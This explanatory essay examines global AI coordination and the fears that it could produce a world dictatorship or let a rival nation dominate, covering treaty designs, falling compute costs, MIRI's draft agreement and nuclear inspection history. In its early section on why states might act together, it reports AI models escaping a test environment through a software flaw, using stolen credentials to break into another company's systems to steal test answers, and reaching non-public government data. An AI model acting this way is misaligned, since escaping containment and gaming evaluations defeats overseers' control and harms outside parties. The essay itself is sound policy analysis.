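# Global AI Coordination and the Fear of World Dictatorship or Rule by a Rival Nation

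## What global coordination on AI would involve and what its critics fear

Global coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is any arrangement by which states jointly limit or steer AI development. It ranges from an agreement between two governments to hold talks, to a binding ban on building certain systems. Most advocates worry that AI is heading towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, and possibly towards loss of control, where AI systems pursue their own ends and humans can no longer stop them.

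Critics raise two main objections. The first is that a body strong enough to restrain AI everywhere might also be able to rule everywhere, and could become a world dictatorship. The second is that the restraint might bind only those who accept it, and a rival state, China in most American versions of the argument, would pull ahead and dominate everyone else. Many people who hold one of these views agree that advanced AI is dangerous but object to global coordination as the remedy.

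Both objections are older than AI. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing that an international authority own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activity. Soviet leaders expected the West to control that authority, and American leaders would not give up their bombs until the controls worked. The plan failed, and the arms race continued.

### Why advocates want states to act together

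An AI accident in one country can affect others. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, a model made by the American company OpenAI got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health-insurance statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a worse case, in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and reached the open internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

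*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the worry of Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, that in six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This forecast comes from an interested party and may prove wrong. But the argument for coordination doesn't depend on damage of that scale, because a country can forbid a dangerous kind of AI at home and still suffer when a system built abroad gets loose.

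The other argument is about the race. Experts Nolan consulted say no single company can credibly slow down alone, since it would risk falling behind less cautious rivals. Governments reason the same way about each other. Game theory distinguishes two quite different situations that "nobody wants to stop first" can describe.

Suppose two rivals each choose between slowing and racing. Both would rather see everyone slow than everyone race, since a race raises the odds of disaster, and both would rather race than slow down alone. The outcome then depends on whether each side prefers winning alone to mutual restraint. If it does, racing is its best move whatever the other side does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and only a deal with real penalties changes the result. If each side prefers mutual restraint, it races only because it fears the other will, and trustworthy information about the other's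 behaviour may be enough to hold both back. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Which game the United States and China are in depends a good deal on what their leaders believe about loss of control, because a government that expects the winner to lose control of its own AI has little reason to want to win.

Companies do take smaller steps on their own. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, over cybersecurity concerns, and Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as its own employees. Stopping altogether is harder. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), both firms were heading for potentially record stock-market listings as their chiefs spoke of slowing down, though OpenAI said it would not list in 2026 while its safety work continued.

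### The forms coordination could take

The weakest form of coordination consists of talks and incident channels. Governments exchange views and promise to warn each other when something goes badly wrong, as Washington and Moscow did through their crisis contacts during the Cold War. No government gives up any capability, but they do need to agree on how to use the channels. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that the United States and China lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

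The next form of coordination is shared standards, under which states agree to ban a few uses of AI or to require that models pass certain tests before release. Amodei ranks several such agreements by difficulty in his September essay. He thinks the most feasible would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to get adversaries to test their models for cyber and biological risks before release, possibly through a global standards body.

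A treaty with inspections adds verification, which lets each party check that the others comply. People usually compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites and report what they find. The agency has no army and cannot make a state obey. In 2003 North Korea withdrew from the treaty that required these inspections, and three years later it tested a nuclear bomb. Inspectors under an AI treaty would mostly look for compute, the processing power used to train or run AI, which can be measured in arithmetic operations or chips.

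A cap or ban on large training runs goes further, because it limits what states may build. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and the biggest runs are a natural target because they need many chips concentrated in a few places. Such limits are one way to bring about a pause, a halt or cap on developing more capable AI. A pause is unilateral if one country does it and mutual if rivals do it together, and a surprising amount of the public argument fails to distinguish the two. Amodei proposes a milder "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems develop improved versions of themselves. He compares it to treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. With any cap, the parties will want to know the breakout time, which is how long a state that abandons the agreement needs to build the forbidden system. If it is five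 weeks rather than five years, the others may learn of the breach too late to respond.

Some proposals would replace the race between countries with a single joint project, in which participating states pool their chips and researchers and nobody else may build the most advanced systems. The Baruch Plan was a roughly similar proposal for atomic energy. The members would have to decide who runs the project and who may use what it produces, decisions that a simple ban doesn't require.

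The most extreme form of global coordination is world government, an authority that can compel all states to obey. A treaty body that can only inspect and report is fundamentally different, however intrusive its inspectors. Few current diplomatic proposals come close to world government. Critics generally argue that weaker forms of coordination lead to it, not that these proposals already amount to it.

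The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a broader term, singleton, for a world with a single highest decision-making agency, whether democratic, tyrannical or artificial. That agency could be a world government, a country with no rivals left, or a superintelligent system that had taken over. The term is useful because it separates the concentration of power from who holds it and how they behave. People who fear coordination and people who fear an unrestrained race often both fear a singleton, but they expect it to come about in different ways.

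### The road to a world dictatorship

Each fear makes a prediction, and each prediction has parts that could fail separately. The fear of world dictatorship runs like this:

1. Governments adopt controls on AI, for the sake of safety and perhaps with wide public support.
2. The controls widen. Rules written for a handful of giant training runs come to cover smaller ones, then chips in general, then ordinary computing and the people who do it.
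3. The controls fall under one authority, either because states hand them over or because the strongest member takes charge.
4. That authority becomes a tyranny. In the worst version it is totalitarian, which means that it seeks to control all of social life and permits no organised opposition.
5. Nobody can undo it. This is lock-in, a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, that becomes nearly impossible to reverse.

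Step 1 alone is just regulation and doesn't need a treaty. The Trump administration spent the early summer of 2026 restricting and selectively releasing advanced models, with few rules and little transparency, according to Nolan. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Critics can fairly cite this as an early example of discretionary power over AI, but advocates of coordination can fairly reply that it arose inside one country without any international agreement, so refusing to coordinate does not stop such power from growing.

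Permanent tyranny would require every step to happen, which lowers its probability. If each of the last four steps had an even chance once the one before it had happened, a control adopted today would lead to permanent tyranny one time in sixteen, or about 6%. These numbers are invented, and the method can mislead because almost anything looks unlikely when split into enough steps, and a real crisis might carry a government through steps 2 and 3 in a single week. Even a one-in-sixteen chance of permanent tyranny would be an appalling risk to take, unless the alternative were worse.

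The same worry extends to companies. After Amodei's essay, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that it made a case for ending open-source AI, whose models anyone can download and run, and for concentrating enormous power in Anthropic. In this version, the authority at step 3 is a company that benefits from rules its smaller competitors cannot meet. The objection is about who designs the controls, and it would apply to national rules as much as to global ones.

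### The road to rule by a rival

The second fear needs fewer steps:

1. One side slows its AI development, alone or under an agreement.
2. The rival does not slow. It never agreed to, or it agreed and cheats.
3. The rival gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals.
4. It uses that advantage to rule, by force or by threats that nobody can afford to defy.

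Whether step 2 happens under a unilateral or a mutual pause makes a large difference to the argument. Under a unilateral pause, the rival can carry on without deceiving anyone. Under a mutual pause, it has to either hide a very large industrial effort or break out openly and finish before the others catch up, so the argument depends on verification and breakout time. Objections to "a pause" often use the unilateral case as their example and then draw a conclusion about both.

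Step 3 requires a decisive lead, and most leads are not decisive. A country whose models are six months ahead of its neighbour's has an advantage in business and espionage, but that does not let it rule the neighbour, which may have nuclear weapons. The step becomes much more plausible if AI systems take over improving AI, because a short lead could then widen by itself. The same process makes advocates of coordination fear loss of control. The more someone expects AI progress to accelerate, the more seriously they have to take both the danger of falling behind and the danger of continuing development.

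American officials tend to speak as though step 3 were the central issue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Amodei, who wants talks with China, thinks a modest slowdown from an extremely fast pace would sacrifice little strategic advantage. The fear is mutual. From Beijing's perspective, the United States is the country most likely to win a race and dictate terms, since it leads in chips and restricts their sale.

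### Which forms each fear applies to

The two fears apply more to some forms of coordination than to others, and a critic who objects to "global control of AI" may have only one or two forms in mind.

| Form | Fear of world dictatorship | Fear of rule by a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and incident channels | Hardly applies: nobody gains power over anybody | Hardly applies: nobody slows down |
| Shared standards and tests | Weak: whoever writes the tests could use them to shut others out | Weak: testing delays releases, and a rival could skip it |
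| Treaty with inspections | Moderate: inspectors need access to data centres and chip records, and could ask for more | Depends on what the treaty limits; inspections make cheating harder but may expose secrets |
| Cap or ban on large training runs | Strong: enforcement may have to widen as training becomes cheaper | Strong, and strongest if only one side stops |
| Single joint project | Strong: step 3 is part of the design | Changes shape: a member could seize or copy the project, or an outsider could race it |
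| World government | Strongest: only steps 4 and 5 remain | Mostly disappears, unless one nation captures the government |

In the middle rows, easing one fear worsens the other. Intrusive inspections and central enforcement would reassure someone who expects China to cheat but alarm someone who expects a world dictatorship. Lighter arrangements would do the reverse. Someone who holds both fears at full strength will reject everything below the second row, which leaves only talks and common tests alongside an AI race.

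### Where matters stand

Diplomacy between the two leading AI powers has so far involved only what is in the top row of the table. People in the industry have asked for more than that, though less than many headlines suggested.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not ask any company to slow down then. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather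 than a pause itself. The statement therefore does not fit neatly into either chain, because it calls for the machinery of step 1 without specifying what the machinery should limit, who should operate it or when it should stop.

Six weeks later some of the same people went further. On 12 September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned in public with a warning about the threat to humanity, Berkowitz reported that Amodei was calling for an immediate slowdown. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI also builds AI and sells Anthropic data-centre capacity. Amodei wanted democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards first and then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Meanwhile, Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked Washington to block sales of the most advanced chips to China.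 One can defend making both requests as a way of negotiating from strength, but Chinese officials could also take the request to block chip sales as proof that the proposed agreements are a trap.

Separately, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation at their summit in May. By July, officials were planning a dialogue that the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described as the first on AI between the two countries under the Trump administration. The dialogue took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

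Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two sides agreed to establish a standing AI dialogue and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists this as item seven. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Two days after the announcement, a Chinese spokesperson was asked whether the bilateral dialogue was enough and said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

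The two governments use different wording for their dialogue on AI, which can confuse readers. The White House text, reproduced in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses the name "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" and "in November". Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so his talking about SI with Xi does not necessarily mean they are discussing machines that outperform all humans.

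On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that technical-level conversations with China had taken place but that there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). A week later, according to EconoTimes, the incident channel still had no publicly stated staffing, no threshold for what counts as an incident and no agreed response to an alert. On 16 November, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

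Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC both leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on security risks and keep the technology under human control. China's official account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's two positions do not necessarily conflict, because a president can accept a limited understanding with one rival and still refuse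 rules that bind every country.

The most definite result came out a day later, and only from the American side. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. If both militaries mean it, the understanding matters a good deal for the risk of accidental war. It doesn't limit either side's development of AI, and Bessent described no way to check compliance.

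It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. No public account of a formal session seems to have appeared by early December. The governments may have met quietly, or may have counted the technical conversations Rubio mentioned or the leaders' own talk in Shenzhen as the exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth encounter of the year according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They will also have to deal with a trade truce that expires on 10 January.

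## How limits on AI could grow into control over all computing

The economist Robin Hanson argued in September 2026 that falling prices would be enough to widen controls on AI, even if nobody wanted more power.

Most advocates of global limits are thinking of the handful of American and Chinese companies that seem able to build the most capable systems. A treaty between the two governments might seem sufficient at first, but the AI ability it restricts gets cheaper every year. Hanson estimates that the cost of having AI answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year over the past four years, give or take a factor of three. Each year, more companies and countries can therefore make, buy or rent an AI as powerful as the ones that first worried the negotiators. To keep the same limit, regulators would have to watch all of them. They might start by monitoring specialised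 chips and data centres, and later extend this to any hardware that can run a powerful AI.

The line between AI and other software is also hard to draw. A law could name the structure that today's leading systems share, but Hanson expects that quite different structures could work too. If the worry is about any program that greatly helps people get things done, most software could qualify. He adds that regulators tend to widen their remit even when technology and public opinion do not change.

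Regulators might avoid this expansion by limiting only the most powerful current systems and freeing each older generation as newer ones overtake it. Hanson grants that this might make sense if stronger AIs could keep weaker ones in check. But if the rules hold back the leaders, everyone else catches up, and more actors still reach the limit. Many nations would then have to obey the regulator, while today's global bodies can mostly just criticize or apply mild pressure. He concludes that AI regulation would in effect require a world government.

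This last step is the weakest. Countries police counterfeit money and aircraft safety under international agreements, using their own officials, and no world government has grown out of either. Hanson's conclusion also requires that the regulator cannot tolerate failures. Counterfeiters often escape punishment, and the banks survive. But if a single hidden project could build an uncontrollable superintelligence, a country that policed its own citizens badly would endanger everyone, and other countries would have a strong reason to take over the policing. The policies of the people most worried about AI would therefore push hardest towards central enforcement. Hanson accepts that a bad enough danger can justify an unreliable and damaging remedy, and he treats the size of the danger as the key question.

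### How fast the price falls

Suppose building an AI with some dangerous ability costs $100 million today. In three years, if the cost falls threefold a year, it will be about $3.7 million, which a university or medium-sized company could afford. If it falls tenfold a year, it will be $100,000, which a group of friends could afford.

| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after three years | Years until it costs $10,000 |
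|---|---|---|
| Twofold | $12.5 million | 13.3 |
| Threefold | $3.7 million | 8.4 |
| Tenfold | $100,000 | 4.0 |
| Fiftyfold | $800 | 2.4 |

Hanson's figure is for the cost of running AI models, which is the right measure for a rule about who may use them. A cap on large training runs would still let people use older models, so how much computing it covered would depend on how quickly training gets cheaper.

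Researchers agree that the compute needed to train AI to a given level of performance is falling fast, but not on how fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated a two- to sixfold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates close to three- or fourfold, one of them from Amodei. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests a much higher rate, comparing models by the least compute that any developer has used to reach each level of ability. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and settled on about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between twofold and fiftyfold.

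It is hard to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given AI capability is falling, because companies often keep their training compute secret and models outgrow each benchmark too quickly for anyone to follow a long trend. Some estimates rest on a handful of models, and one of these implied an absurd 30,000-fold fall per year. Most estimates also miss much of the progress in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach an already trained model to reason or follow instructions.

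Better chips lower the price further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts that gain at about 1.3-fold a year, which multiplies the gain from software. With Ho's best guess for software, the combined gain is thirteenfold a year, so an ability that first cost $100 million would cost about $46,000 after three years.

Hanson's conclusion still holds under the measured training rates, but its timing is very uncertain. After a treaty, private individuals could build the forbidden system in little more than two years at the fast end of Ho's range, or in more than a decade at the slow end. Negotiators would have to choose a limit without knowing which rate would apply.

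### Whether a cap would slow the fall

All these rates come from a world without a cap, where companies keep building bigger models, and some of the progress may come from building them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. According to Ho's account of the experiments, it was 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations and 26-fold at thirty times that scale. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data explain 88% of the total 3,360-fold efficiency gain.

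If this is right, a treaty that froze the size of training runs would also remove one source of efficiency gains in AI. The gains would be smallest on small machines, the ones Hanson expects regulators to end up policing. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations and the headline results extrapolate to runs a hundred thousand times larger.

Ho also thinks that much of the progress comes from better training data, which a cap on size would not obviously stop. One way to get such data is distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the original training compute. Developers could still use today's large models to train small ones after a treaty took effect. A cap would probably slow the fall in the compute needed to train a capable model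 without stopping it, so anyone who wants the cap to last has to address research as well.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Hanson sees the spread of dangerous abilities as a reason to be wary of starting to limit AI. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), has a similar worry but sees it as a reason to consider much stronger government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and we can't put any back. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

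His main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy fails because students work out the method for themselves. In his optimistic version, governments then confiscate glass, raid homes, pay informers and execute people on the spot for owning forbidden materials. In the other, civil wars fought with nuclear weapons break society down until nobody can assemble a bomb.

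The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The default condition has these features:

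- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its gravest coordination problems, especially where national security is at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many act from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom thinks changing human motives is not a practical general solution, which leaves stronger preventive policing and global governance. Preventive policing would let states intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. Global governance would make states cooperate even when they have strong incentives to refuse. He argues that together they would stabilise the world against most black balls.

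To show how far the policing might go, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1% of global output. The $140 is an assumed future price, and the total for eight billion people would be over $1 trillion a year. Even so, lack of money might not be what prevents such a system.

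Bostrom did not propose building the panopticon, though critics sometimes cite it as if he had. He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't judge whether its remedies would be desirable overall. He warns that the remedies could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose itself on all aspects of life. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He also admits that a surveillance system built for emergencies risks "turnkey totalitarianism", even if nobody intends to use it that way. As a safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system reveals anything, though he leaves open how well that would work in practice.

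The panopticon is a response to only one kind of danger, a technology so cheap that individuals can use it to cause mass destruction. A race between states calls for inspections and enforcement between governments, not cameras around people's necks. When AI takes tens of thousands of specialised chips to train, the danger still comes mainly from governments and large companies. It would also come from individuals if prices fell far enough, so the case for the panopticon depends largely on whether a treaty could keep prices from falling that far.

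### What a detailed draft would control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, tried to design such a treaty in November 2025. MIRI thinks superintelligence built by current methods would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They acknowledge that the political will to adopt the draft does not exist, and they call its numbers guesses, but the draft is specific enough to test Hanson's prediction.

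The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The largest runs so far have probably passed 10²⁶, at least a hundred times the ban's threshold. The draft measures hardware in H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to keep their chips in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose that number partly because 16 H100s can complete a 10²² run in about a week but would need two years for a 10²⁴ run.

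| Who | What the draft would require |
|---|---|
| Developer training above 10²⁴ operations | Stop, unless the treaty body grants an exception |
| Developer training between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Submit code and data; obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Owner of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent | Declare them within 120 days and accept continuous monitoring |
| Maker of AI chips | Let inspectors follow each chip from fabrication to installation |
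| Researcher in or near a restricted field | Possible interviews, monitoring of employment and auditors in the workplace |
| Military or intelligence agency | Accept monitoring, possibly with less physical access for foreign inspectors |
| Owner of a laptop or a few AI chips | Normally nothing, if the chips stay unconnected and out of forbidden training |

Most people would notice little change, because they could keep using existing chatbots and companies could keep developing narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. That counts against the idea that any serious limit on AI requires monitoring everyone from the start.

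Hanson's mechanism is still present in the draft, and Scher and colleagues describe it themselves. If training becomes three times more efficient each year, the clusters that inspectors must watch become three times smaller each year. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, to fewer than two after two years, and below a single chip in the third. At a tenfold rate, it would fall below a single chip in the second year. They write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that nobody knows whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), an earlier draft, included yearly reviews because the thresholds would have to come down.

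MIRI's solution is to restrict research that makes AI cheaper. The restrictions cover better general training methods, ways of spreading training across small clusters, and more efficient AI chips. Where research is prohibited outright, states may not fund, publish or teach it. The scheme monitors people who might find ways to build AI with fewer computers, to avoid having to monitor every computer.

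The number of people affected depends on where officials draw the line. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban on teaching certain ideas is also a different kind of intrusion from a register of chips, even if it affects far fewer people.

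The limits could widen without a new treaty. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the draft's technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of forbidden research, though the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The authors already mention eight H100s as a possible later limit. The draft would also bar members from selling advanced non-AI chips to outsiders without authorisation. It defines "advanced" as any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in ordinary modern laptops and phones.

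The governing council would initially have two members, the United States and China. Either could veto a decision, and together they could amend the treaty for everyone. Other treaty members could only recommend changes. A state that left would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. If credible evidence showed that any state was working towards superintelligence, treaty members could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The draft forbids them to seize territory or change a regime in the process, and the council would review each action afterwards.

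The draft would set up something closer to joint rule by two powers over a single industry than to a world government. It would have no army of its own, and neither Washington nor Beijing could command the other. But within that industry, it would claim the right to compel every other state, including those that never signed. Hanson is right that a limit of this kind needs far more than a body of inspectors. The decisions on which Washington and Beijing agree would be the least supervised.

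### Why early limits might stay narrow

The most practical reply to Hanson is that regulators can watch the few factories that make nearly all powerful chips, instead of everyone who wants them. According to Scher and colleagues, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and two or three firms dominate the specialised memory.

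This helps more with new chips than with those already sold. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Whether a determined state could hide such a site is a separate question. Falling prices therefore matter even if there are still only a few factories, because the fewer chips a dangerous system needs, the more of the existing stock is worth tracking down.

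Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, reply more broadly in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that banning one more technology would add little to state power. They concede that in ten years people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a laptop, so they propose stopping research and chip improvement before then, while a ban can still concentrate on large data centres.

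Limits on AI chips are harder to inspect than limits on nuclear weapons, which weakens the comparison with arms treaties. Large quantities of uranium have two main uses, bombs and electricity, and an inspector can track the fuel without monitoring how people use the electricity. AI chips do thousands of legitimate jobs, and a forbidden job may run on the same machine as permitted ones. The inspector therefore needs some information about what the machine is doing, which may include other people's private business. Scher and colleagues hope to limit the intrusion by slowing the connections between chips, since training needs much faster links than running a finished model does. Inspectors would then know what kind of work the chips were doing without seeing its content, but this approach relies on the AI methods of 2025.

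Peter Barnett, a co-author of the MIRI draft, used Hanson's premise to argue for acting early. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, published in August, gives a range of three- to sixtyfold for how much the compute needed for training falls each year. If progress continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model, he writes, governance based on compute would probably become infeasible. He wants governments to track AI chips now, keep the supply chain concentrated, begin sharing information with rivals and require developers to report dangerous capabilities. These measures would keep a narrow halt possible without halting development now, so that a frightened government would not later have to choose between very intrusive controls and none.

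Barnett's best point is that preventing the training of a catastrophically dangerous model is far less intrusive than containing the model once it exists. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, fit on an ordinary disk. Once someone copies a dangerous model, regulators have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

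That point has become more pressing since MIRI published its draft. The draft leaves existing models running because, in August 2025, they did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. Epoch AI has since found, in *AI software progress*, that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very demanding code rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. Epoch treats this as a sign that AI is helping, not proof that it can do the research alone. If such models spread before a treaty exists, even a treaty about training would have to deal with people who only run them.

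Hanson could answer that Barnett's light controls are the first step of the process Hanson fears. They include chips that work only while they securely report their location, and a shift from selling chips to small buyers towards renting them computing power over the internet. Both would be useful to a government with worse intentions. Bostrom considered the same dilemma for surveillance and suggested that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. That seems right if the crisis is likely to come anyway, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated and so expects the early controls to have drawbacks and prevent nothing.

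### What happened with nuclear inspections

Nuclear safeguards are a useful test case because they have been expanded once. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. Iraq accepted those checks, but after the Gulf War inspectors discovered that it had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a complex they had regularly visited.

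The rules then widened, much as Hanson would predict. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model protocol that allows inspectors to look for undeclared material and interview site operators. By June 2025 it applied in 144 states, according to Scher and colleagues. The agency now monitors more than 700 facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

No world government followed. Each state had to accept the new protocol for itself, and the agency gained no power to enforce it. Individual states were the ones that used force. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed a separate UN inspection body, and Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. This history is good evidence that inspections grow after a failure, but little evidence that inspectors end up ruling. On this record, the abuse to worry about is strong countries enforcing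 the rules against weak ones while keeping their own weapons.

AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons for two reasons. First, enriching uranium still takes a conspicuous industrial plant, while the price of building an AI of a given ability falls several times over each year, so inspectors would eventually have to check offices and homes. Second, the nuclear system has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the main treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have the bomb. Scher and colleagues consider one superintelligence built outside their proposed agreement as dangerous as a mass exchange of thermonuclear weapons, so a regime built on their view could not survive even one such failure.

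## How temporary emergency measures could become permanent

Controls can also widen because people are frightened. After an attack, an epidemic or a financial crash, voters want protection, and legislators give an authority exceptional powers to provide it. The authority may still hold those powers when the danger has passed. The falling costs Hanson describes would take years to widen controls on AI, but a frightening enough incident could widen them in weeks.

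### Peter Thiel's two dangers

The best-known version of this argument comes from Peter Thiel, an American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Thiel uses Armageddon, the last battle in the Bible, to represent catastrophes such as nuclear war, pandemics and runaway AI, and the Antichrist, a false saviour who appears near the end of the world, to represent a one-world state. In a conversation that the Hoover Institution recorded in October 2024, Thiel said that the Antichrist could be a type of person, a system such as communism, or the final dictator of such a state.

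Peter Thiel finds the same gap in the plots of two old books. Vladimir Solovyov's tale of the Antichrist (1900) and Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World*, from the same decade, both describe a charismatic man who comes to rule the world, but neither explains why people let him. Thiel thinks the explanation became available in 1945. Once weapons could end civilisation, a ruler could win power by talking constantly about Armageddon and offering to prevent it. Thiel treats a 1946 film about atomic energy, *One World or None*, as an early example of this offer, and Nick Bostrom's case for global governance as a recent one. He considers "peace and safety", a phrase from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, to be the Antichrist's slogan, and thinks it is far more persuasive when the alternative is the destruction of everything than it would have been in 1750.

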